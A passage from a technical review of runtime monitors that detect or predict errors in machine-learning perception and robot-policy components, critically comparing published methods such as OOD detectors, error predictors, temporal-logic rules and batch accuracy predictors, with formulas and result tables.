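That last comparison may reflect how the score is calculated more than how good the models are. To compare predictions with outcomes, researchers group cases that received the same prediction. A plain tree has few leaves, so its groups are large. A smooth model gives almost every image its own prediction, and in a group of one the observed error rate can only be 0 or 100%, so even a sensible prediction of 30% looks badly wrong. The soft tree's results fit this explanation, because mismatch between predictions and outcomes accounts for 0.16238 of its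 total score of 0.16239. The total scores, which don't depend on grouping, differ little between the forest and the plain tree.

The plain tree is still easier to defend in a safety case, because an engineer can follow a single path to a leaf, read the conditions along it, and count the errors at that leaf. With a forest, the engineer would have to follow a path through every tree.

### Explaining which conditions cause errors

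Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) also aim for readable conditions in the monitor they describe in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They object that behaviour oracles, the monitors from Michigan State, are themselves neural networks that nobody can interpret. This criticism is only partly fair to Langford's version, which estimates conditions such as the intensity of the rain before it predicts their effect.

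Salvi and colleagues learn fuzzy rules instead. Each rule centres on a prototype, a typical set of conditions such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67, and predicts whether the component will be right or wrong there. A new situation $\mathbf{o}$ belongs to the rule with prototype $\mathbf{p}_k$ to the degree

$$\mu_k(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \mathbf{o} - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert^2 / \sigma_k^2}$$

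where $\sigma_k$ describes the spread of the rule's training cases. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma_k$ and 0.2 at twice that distance, so the rules have no hard boundaries.

Each training case is labelled with whether the component's output was right or wrong. The algorithm tests its current rules on every new case before learning from it, and adds a rule when no existing prototype is close to the case. Engineers can therefore update the monitor after they retrain the component, without starting again. They can also list the prototypes where the component performs well and use the list in the safety case to define where the car may rely on the component. In tests on recorded driving data, Salvi and colleagues report that the monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while maintaining availability.

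They estimate the margin of error for each rule with a formula proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}$, where $\gamma$ is the observed error rate and $n$ the number of cases. This formula is unsafe when errors are rare. If a rule covers ten cases and the component gets all ten right, $\gamma$ and the margin are both 0, as if ten successes proved that the component never fails. The formula for an error-free leaf would give an upper bound of 37% on the error rate at 99% confidence, and an engineer should use it for such rules too.

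Scarce data is a central concern of *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026). Its method divides the ODD into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and keeps a running estimate of the component's reliability in each. It doesn't raise an alarm about single outputs, but it could keep a wrapper's error counts up to date after release. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle but its outputs don't affect the driving. Someone still has to establish afterwards which outputs were right.

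With $r$ successes and $s$ failures in a situation, the estimated reliability is

$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}$$

Here $a$ is the reliability assumed before any evidence, and $W$ is the weight of that assumption. Herd and colleagues use $a = 0.5$ and $W = 2$, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They also report the uncertainty, $W/(r+s+W)$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the car can't identify the situation with certainty, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probability. For example, if the probability of rain was 80% when a failure happened, it counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

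They applied this to an object detector on BDD100K, a large collection of annotated driving images. The detector found 65% of the people across all conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimated detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, about a thousand times that of the pooled figure. These 22 cases are enough to show that the pooled figure is misleading in such conditions, because the 95% confidence interval, if the cases are independent, runs from about 8% to 45%, well below 65%.

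Dividing the ODD more finely can expose more weaknesses of this kind, but it leaves fewer examples in each situation. There was only one example of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the estimate of 33% mostly reflects the starting assumption. Herd and colleagues point out that a realistic ODD with dozens of dimensions would have a huge number of situations, many with almost no examples. Their method also counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead.

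### Reading the component's activations

All these monitors use a few measured conditions to describe an image. The component's activations contain far more detail about the image, and some of them might reveal an error that isn't apparent from the final answer. *ReRead* (2026) offers some support for this idea from robotics. Its premise is that a policy, a network that chooses a robot's movements, can hold the information it needs and still choose the wrong action. A small added network that received only the policy's stored internal values, without the camera images, raised success on one ambiguous task from 0% to 36% by correcting the policy's actions. However, the experiment tested correcting errors, which is a separate problem from detecting them.

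*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) presents a detector for errors made by ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. ResNet-50 labels 94% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The detector treats activations from five points in the network as signals and extracts their frequencies, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A second network, about 5% of ResNet-50's size, combines these features into an estimated chance of error.

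Engineers can degrade data on purpose and still label each output separately. The detector is trained this way, in stages. For the first ten passes through the data, it learns from the component's natural errors. The next ten add shifted inputs, which are images with small rotations, displacements or random noise. Later passes add perturbed inputs, which have tiny changes calculated to mislead the component, and the last ten passes mix all three.

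Arunan J reports an AUROC of 79.0 ± 25.3% over three training runs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. It doesn't depend on a warning threshold, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

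The average is misleading because the three runs, which differed only in their random starting values, scored 90.9%, 96.2% and 50.0%. Two detectors worked well and one learned nothing useful. Three runs are too few to estimate how often training fails.

There are reasons to doubt even the good runs. The detector was trained and evaluated on the component's errors in the same validation set, with no stated separation between the two groups. If the images overlapped, the detector could have scored well by memorising them. The competing methods also did suspiciously badly. One of them, the component's highest confidence score, reached only 50.5%, although classifiers are usually at least somewhat less confident when they are wrong. Another scored 32.7%, so reversing its ranking would have given 67.3%, better than any of the competing methods.

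The proposed explanation has little support either. Arunan J expected the frequencies in the activations to change more sharply from layer to layer when the component is wrong. The measured difference was 1.9%, and the values for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that this signal alone would give an AUROC of about 54%. Removing the frequency analysis from the detector raised its score from 90.9% to 95.8%. With ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, the detector scored 51.9%.

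A detector's output of 0.7 has no clear meaning on its own, because it lacks the conditions that an engineer can read and the errors that an engineer can count in a wrapper's leaf. Engineers can calibrate the score in the same way as a leaf. They would run the detector on fresh labelled images, group the images by score, and compute an upper bound on the error rate in each group. A detector from the failed run would show similar error rates in every group, and the team would discard it before release. Calibration would not help with errors that leave no trace in the activations, a weakness that the monitor inherits from the component.

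### Predicting failures of robot policies

For robots, an output is wrong if the action leads to failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors, including SAFE, which uses a policy's internal activations. The paper's own monitor, also called ReAP, predicts errors from the camera images and the policy's proposed action rather than its activations.

ReAP uses a detector to estimate from the current images how likely the robot is to fail. A predictor then estimates the features the detector would extract from the scene after the proposed action, and the detector's final layer scores those features for failure risk. The monitor can therefore warn before the robot moves.

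Nobody marks the moment when a run goes wrong, so the training labels come from complete runs and are coarser than a record of right and wrong outputs. Every image in a successful run gets a target of 0. In a failed run, the target rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so an image a fifth of the way through gets 0.2 even if the robot has made no mistake yet.

The table below shows balanced accuracy on simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, so random guessing would score 50%. The SAFE figures are for the simpler of the two versions tested.

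| Robot policy | SAFE (activations) | ReAP (images and action) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69% | 77% |
| π0 | 87% | 87% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| Fast-WAM | 56% | 78% |

SAFE performs as well as ReAP on one policy and close to chance on another, so how useful activations are seems to depend heavily on the component. In real-robot tests, SAFE scored higher than ReAP when the robot was folding cloth and lower when it was stacking plates or picking up cubes, on a measure that also rewards early warnings. SAFE adds almost no delay because the policy has already computed the activations, while ReAP's predictor adds about 14 milliseconds.

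ReAP appears to use the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with actions from other runs of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also uses activations, but with a method meant to make the warnings readable. The method combines a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, with a rule for naming the concepts involved.

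Each of these scores needs an alarm threshold. Liu and colleagues set theirs using conformal calibration, which guarantees an error rate without assuming the shape of the score's distribution. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. A new successful run is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. ReAP sounds the alarm when either of its two scores exceeds its threshold, so if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%.

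This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. For a sign reader, where a missed error may be the greater danger, engineers could calibrate on errors instead. With the error scores of 99 misread signs, they would set the threshold at the fifth smallest, and the chance that a new misreading scores below it would be at most 5%. If many correct readings also score above that threshold, the false alarms might greatly reduce the sign reader's availability. Both guarantees hold only while new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases, so a kind of error absent from the 99 could go undetected every time.

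## Detecting unfamiliar inputs or broken rules instead

State monitors and error predictors both learn from failures that engineers have already produced or collected. But engineers cannot predict every way a sign reader will fail on the road, and the failures they miss may be the most dangerous. An engineer who degrades images with haze and blur, for example, may never think of snow stuck to half a sign. Engineers can instead model what is normal, or write down rules that must always hold, and treat any departure as a warning, which requires no examples of failure.

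*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* argues that a monitor's main purpose is to deal with hazards that nobody foresaw. If developers have examples of a hazard, they would normally add them to the component's training data so that it learns to handle them. On this view, a monitor trained on hazy signs guards against a problem that developers could have fixed by training the component on those signs.

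This is only partly right, because training cannot fix every degradation. When haze removes nearly all the contrast between digit and background, no classifier can read the sign, and the car still needs a warning. But the argument is hard to rebut for hazards that nobody anticipated.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) traces the difficulty to the "closed-world assumption" that data in operation will come from the same distribution as the training and test data. The paper gives three examples of traffic signs for which this assumption fails. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The component may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training.

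Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for all three cases. A detector that compares inputs with the training images could flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but not a familiar sign that the component never learned to read.

### A detector based on four image properties

Dario and colleagues built a simple OOD detector for a landing system, whose component finds the runway in an image from the aircraft's camera. The detector reduces each image to four numbers:

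- brightness, or how light the image is overall;
- saturation, or how vivid its colours are;
- entropy, or how varied its pixel values are;
- edge amount, or how much of the image consists of sharp changes, such as the outline of the runway.

Entropy is the least familiar of these. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness level $i$, the usual formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Image entropy ranges from 0 for a uniform grey image to 8 for one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally.

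The engineers compute the four numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property. Its density is proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ control its shape. They then set cut-offs at the extremes of each curve, for instance so that only 1% of the values lie beyond them. In operation, the detector computes the same four numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any of them falls outside its range.

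If the brightness cut-offs are 0.30 and 0.75, the detector rejects an image with a brightness of 0.80, even if the component handles it well. Haze shrinks the difference between neighbouring pixels, so thick haze pushes the edge amount below its lower cut-off. Smoke or a steamed-up lens can do the same, so the detector can also respond to hazards that the engineers never listed or simulated.

Each property checked adds false alarms. If the cut-offs exclude 1% of the training images at each end, the four checks together can reject up to 8% of images that resemble the training set. The detector also checks each property separately, so it accepts a very bright image with very few edges if both values are just within range, even if no training image had both. Dario and colleagues chose this design to illustrate the principle, and more complex detectors can consider several properties together.

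Unfamiliar content is harder to detect than unfamiliar appearance. A 20 km/h sign has almost the same brightness and edges as a 30 km/h sign, so a detector would have to interpret the image to detect that the number is new. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* discusses inputs that can look valid but do not activate the features the component relies on. Appearance does not help to detect these inputs.

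These monitors also need cut-offs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* chose them automatically for 24 monitors by maximising the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejected outputs that are wrong. In 116 of 864 experiments, the cut-off rejected every image. If 60% of outputs are wrong, rejecting everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 score of 0.75, which a mediocre monitor may be unable to beat. Engineers therefore need to check how many correct outputs a cut-off rejects before trusting a high F1 score.

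### Unfamiliar inputs with right answers

Guérin and colleagues make the most direct criticism of OOD detection, arguing that it solves the wrong problem. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps and measured an image classifier's accuracy at each one. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images are already unlike the training data, but the classifier still gets about four out of five right. The concept of an "unfamiliar" image doesn't determine how much brightening should make a monitor start rejecting images.

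Guérin and colleagues do mention one unambiguous definition, which counts a set of images as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the component's accuracy on it falls below a user-chosen threshold. Vardal and colleagues label their degraded datasets in almost exactly this way. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition depends on the component and describes a whole set, not a single image. They suggest using it to detect a drop in performance over time.

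Their main experiment tested how safe a component would be with a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Some sets contained objects the classifier had no class for, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and others contained images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. With two classifiers per collection, this made 54 scenarios. Since the researchers knew which images came from the unfamiliar sets, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted all the others.

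The perfect detector did best on objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes, because the classifier always gets them wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the images were altered, and it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier with 92% accuracy on ordinary images processes 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of unknown objects. It misclassifies 800 of the ordinary images and all 10,000 of the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If there are only 100 images of unknown objects, as might happen on a road where most signs are familiar, the same detector catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11%, because the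 other 800 are on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to recognise unfamiliar images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activations that the training images produce and rejects any input whose activations fall outside. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor by OOD scores could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

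In their last experiment, the researchers removed misclassified training images before drawing the boxes. For one classifier, these were 127 of 50,000 images. The monitor's average recall rose from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it shows that a monitor that models only normal inputs can benefit from a record of the component's errors.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

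Dario and colleagues tested their OOD detector together with two other monitors. The component was a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, which they trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the component missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or placed its box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the component got 20.2% of the images wrong.

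The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's distance from the runway, its two approach angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw against fixed limits, without using the image. Roll, for example, must be within 10 degrees of level. The activation-based monitor works like Outside-the-Box, with boxes around the values that the component produced for correct detections.

The table shows the results for each monitor and combination. The last column gives the share of rejected images that were errors, calculated from the published figures.

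| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD + activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

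Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, at an availability cost of 0.311. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since each one adds to the safety gain. The results in the last column are less favourable. The monitors rejected 41% of all images, so rejecting images at random at the same rate would have caught 41% of the errors. The component was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, which is not much better than its 20.2% error rate on all images.

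The activation-based monitor accounts for most of the advantage over random rejection. The error rate among images rejected by the ODD monitor or the OOD detector was hardly higher than in the test set as a whole. Each caught about 100 errors or fewer, so the difference could be due to chance. This is a harsh way to judge the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to keep the system within its specification. The OOD detector's result supports the argument that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error. The detector rejected 19% of the test images, more than double the 8% expected for images like the training set, so new runways alone may have triggered many of its alarms.

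In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same test images in 15 ways, using five types of corruption at three strengths each. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's position or attitude. The table below shows five of the 15 cases, with each figure given as a share of all images.

| Corruption | Component's errors | Errors caught, OOD | Correct outputs rejected, OOD | Errors caught, activations | Correct outputs rejected, activations |
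|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |

Under mild Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle to the image, the OOD detector caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the component was right on 68% of them. The detector missed no errors in six of the 15 cases, and in all six it rejected nearly every image. Dario and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that such corruptions are rare in practice. Their argument is reasonable for a broken camera, which may call for ignoring every image, but less convincing for fog, which is common at many airports.

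The OOD detector could also fail to respond when the component's performance dropped. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the component's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the detector rejected 19% of images, the same share as without the blur. In strong fog it rejected 95%, although the component was more accurate there (71%) than in the frosted blur (61%). Under the thresholds from the speed-sign experiment, strong fog would barely count as "normal", and medium frosted blur would count as "restricted".

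The activation-based monitor did worse than chance under noise. With medium Gaussian noise, the component was wrong on 60% of the images. The monitor rejected only 6% of these wrong outputs, but 37% of the correct ones. One likely reason is that it examines the activations behind each box the component draws. If noise makes the component miss the runway altogether, there is no box to examine.

A state monitor is meant to avoid the mismatch between fog and frosted blur, since its labels come from the component's accuracy in each condition. The runway study does not test this, because Dario and colleagues trained none of their monitors on labelled degraded data. A state monitor trained without frosted blur might have missed it too. The study does show that the alternatives are not ready either, as Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical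 systems.

### Rules for the component's outputs

Instead of learning what normal images look like, engineers can state what the component's outputs must always satisfy. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a system of this kind called FAME. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured values change over time. One of their examples is

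$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \,\land\, \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

$G$ means "always", and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the component's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. Software turns the formula into a small monitoring program. In the experiment, this program used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the component.

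The component, YOLOv4, was an earlier relative of the runway detector and had to find pedestrians in the CARLA simulator. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6% in such conditions. Another 100 runs added rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The component failed without any internal sign of trouble in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

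In one run, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the component lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian the component had already detected vanished without leaving the area ahead. There would have been no such contradiction if the pedestrian had first stepped into view during the glare.

In both runs that the monitor missed, the component classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. No rule covered this error, and Yang and Wang propose a new one that forbids classifying a true pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor can check this rule only in a simulator, where the true identity of every object is known. On the road, engineers would need a substitute, such as "an object classified as a statue must not move", which would miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

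The 94% detection rate also covers only violations of the rule that the monitor checks, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the component's output broke that rule. It therefore gives little evidence of how well the monitor would detect errors that no rule covers. Yang and Wang also report false alarms only for the ordinary runs, not for the 69 difficult runs in which the component did not fail, where false alarms would be more likely.

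Writing rules also requires anticipating failures. FAME's designers simulate rain, glare and sensor faults to find cases that a rule handles badly. Like Vardal and colleagues, they degrade data on purpose, but they use it to revise the rule instead of to train a network. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the system cannot protect against "unknown unknowns" outside its rules.

A simple rule can still be useful when a component's outputs contradict each other. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unspecified object, a bicycle and an unknown object, often switching back and forth, so it never determined her path. A rule against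 repeated changes of class could have raised an alarm well before the impact without identifying her.

### Guards that engineers can assure

A monitor is useful in a safety case only if engineers can show that it is reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby call monitors guards, and distinguish those that conventional engineering can assure from those that depend on machine learning. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, it can have an assured guard, because a conventional navigation system can measure its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

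A car in traffic is much harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe given the positions of everyone nearby, but those positions come from a perception system that uses machine learning. If that system misses a pedestrian, the software checks the manoeuvre as if the road were empty and approves it. FAME has the same limitation. Formal methods can show that its program checks a rule correctly, but not that an object classified as a statue is a statue.

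One remedy is a guard with simple sensors and no machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a guard can be assured but is crude. It can brake hard for harmless objects, and it addresses only one kind of accident, forward collisions. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections.

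The same dilemma arises in the runway study. Its ODD monitor would be the easiest of the three to assure because it only compares six measurements with fixed limits, but it was hardly better than chance at finding the component's errors. A monitor that detects errors in reading images usually has to process the images itself. If it learns to do so from data, it is difficult to assure for the same reasons as the component.

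Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. There, a limitation system intervenes first to keep the plant running within safe bounds, so the separate shutdown system that guarantees safety rarely has to act. In a car, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, and the emergency system would then brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system that treats the object as an unknown obstacle could change lanes earlier.

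A state monitor would fit into this middle layer. Engineers would only have to prove that it makes emergency interventions rare enough to be tolerable, not that it catches nearly every dangerous condition. The guarantee would have to come from something simpler. For the sign reader, this might be a fixed speed cap for each type of road that applies whatever the classifier reads. A learned monitor does not provide the guarantee by itself. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly demonstrate this independence.

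Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a more demanding role for a detector. Engineers would divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", such as dense traffic and open motorway, and build a separate assured guard for each. The traffic guard might use radar and emergency braking, while the motorway guard might use longer-range cameras and reduce the car's speed. The detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard, much as a state monitor classifies the conditions and chooses a response. A mistake could leave the car with the wrong guard, so Bloomfield and Rushby require the detector itself to be assured. They think this may be achievable because the task seems fairly simple. Distinguishing a motorway from a traffic jam probably is simple, but it is harder to judge from a single image whether haze and blur have pushed a classifier's accuracy below 70%, and the speed-sign monitor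 got 8% of its test images wrong.

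## Can a label for a whole dataset guide a decision about one input?

Even a state monitor that judged haze and blur perfectly would let many misread signs through. An image is labelled "normal" if the component correctly reads at least 70% of the degraded dataset it belongs to, so the component may misread up to 30% of the images with this label. Anyone who expects a monitor to discard wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues do, will see this as a serious flaw.

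How serious it is depends on where the errors occur. The table below divides 10,000 sign readings among the three operating states, using invented figures for a region where thick fog is rare.

| Operating state | Share of readings | Component's accuracy | Errors | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 98% | 194 | 9,506 |
| Restricted | 2% | 55% | 90 | 110 |
| Stop | 1% | 25% | 75 | 25 |

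A perfect state monitor flags the 300 readings in the restricted and stop states. These include 165 of the 359 errors, or 46%. The other 194 errors occur in the normal state, where the error rate is low but the car does nearly all its driving.

Even 46% may be too high, because it assumes the component is 98% accurate throughout the normal state. If 700 of the 9,700 normal readings are taken in light haze, where the component is right 75% of the time, total errors rise to 520 and the monitor's share of them falls to 32%.

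More than half of the readings that the state monitor flags are wrong. An error predictor with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch 251 errors instead of 165, but it would also reject 964 correct readings instead of 135. The comparison favours the state monitor because it assumes that only that monitor is perfect, but it does show that looking for rare errors in clear weather means rejecting many correct readings.

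### Isolated and persistent errors

Defenders of state monitors usually argue that the monitor is meant to choose a mode of operation, not to judge each image. A car slows down for the next stretch of road, and for that decision the expected accuracy matters more than whether the latest reading is right. Vardal and colleagues note that many systems receive a continuous stream of data, so one wrong output may not change what the system does.

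Some errors are also harmless. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. An error predictor would correctly flag this output, but the warning would not make anyone safer.

Persistent degradation is more dangerous because it defeats safeguards against isolated errors. Suppose the car takes five readings of each sign and acts on the majority. If errors are independent, the correct answer fails to win a majority for fewer than 1 sign in 10,000 at 98% accuracy, but for 41% of signs at 55% accuracy and 90% at 25%. With the mix in the table, the vote would fail for about 172 of 10,000 signs, all but one of them in the restricted or stop state. The perfect state monitor would cover more than 99% of the failures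 that affect the car's behaviour.

But errors on the same sign are far from independent. In Groß and colleagues' tests, nearly half of them remained after a majority vote over ten readings. If half of the errors in the normal state remain after the vote, they add 97 failures per 10,000 signs, and the state monitor's share drops to about 64%. If graffiti makes the classifier read a 60 sign as 80 in every frame, the error is as persistent as one caused by fog, but the state monitor doesn't flag it because the weather is clear.

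The defence therefore depends on how many errors in the normal state are isolated, which engineers can measure. The safety case also has to show that the remaining errors are tolerable without the monitor. This may be feasible at 98% accuracy, but it would be much harder in a condition that barely qualifies as "normal" at 70%.

### Predicting accuracy for a batch

In the speed-sign experiment, the label applies to a whole dataset, but the monitor receives only one image. One remedy is to use a performance predictor, which takes a batch of inputs and estimates the component's accuracy on that batch.

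Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, proposed such a predictor for people who use a pretrained model and cannot tell whether to trust it on new data. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) developed the idea further. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, a software tool from the Spanish bank, implements it in four steps:

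1. Corrupt a labelled dataset that the component did not see in training, in many different ways.
2. For each corrupted version, record the component's score and the percentiles of its outputs, such as the value below which 5% of the outputs fall.
3. Train a regression model to predict the score from the percentiles.
4. In operation, compute the same percentiles for a batch of unlabelled inputs and use the regression model to estimate the score.

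The first steps are nearly the same as for a state monitor, but each corrupted dataset becomes a single training example, and the predictor, a regression model, takes as input the pattern of the component's outputs across the whole set. The component's confidence doesn't have to match its accuracy. If the component is typically 90% confident in thick haze but only 60% accurate, the predictor can learn that pairing. The predictor fails when two conditions produce the same pattern of outputs but different accuracies.

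*Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* reports that the method predicts performance reliably in most cases, and that it beats several alternatives even when the data contain errors nobody specified. BBVA is more cautious in its documentation, recommending the method when engineers know in advance what kind of shift to expect and warning that it cannot detect every drop in performance.

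Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, built a similar predictor for images. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they made 3,000 altered copies of a labelled image collection. Each copy had new backgrounds and three transformations chosen at random from six, including rotation and changes in brightness or sharpness. They trained the predictor on 2,000 copies and validated it on the rest.

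Their predictor describes each dataset by the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. One of its inputs is the Fréchet distance, which measures how far those activations have moved from their values on the training data:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0 + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu$ are the average activations on the training data and the new dataset, and $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma$ describe how the activations vary together. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A small neural network estimates the accuracy from this distance, the averages and a compressed version of $\Sigma$.

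Deng and Zheng then tested the predictor on collections of real images that it had not been trained on, and repeated the experiment with a classifier of everyday objects. The table compares the neural network with two simpler methods. One predicts accuracy from the Fréchet distance alone, and the other counts an answer as correct if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7. All figures are percentages.

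| Collection | True accuracy | Neural network | Distance alone | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 10.1 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 64.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4 | 89.4 | 79.8 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 90.2 |

The neural network's root-mean-square error was 1.5 percentage points on digits and 3.0 on objects. Counting confident answers gave an error of only 1.5 points on objects, but 18 on digits. That method is also sensitive to the confidence cut-off, and nobody can choose the best cut-off without labels.

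The Caltech result is another example of why unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error. The Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds, so they look unlike the training images but are easy to classify. The accuracy estimate based on distance alone was almost 14 points too low, while the neural network's estimate was off by only 4 points.

However, these five collections are an easy test of choosing an operating state. With thresholds of 70% and 40%, all three methods in the table would assign the right state every time, because none of the true accuracies is close to a threshold. A useful test would need many datasets with true accuracies near a threshold, for example between 65% and 75%.

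Deng and Zheng acknowledge that the predictor will also give a wrong accuracy if a batch contains only classes that the component has never learned, such as 20 km/h signs. They suggest adding an OOD detector to reject such batches. Their neural network also works better with large batches. Each altered copy of the digits had 10,000 images, as many as the original collection, and a car in fog cannot wait to collect that many.

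### Averaging individual estimates

An error predictor can also produce a batch estimate. If $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance that output $i$ is correct, the estimated accuracy for $n$ outputs is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i$$

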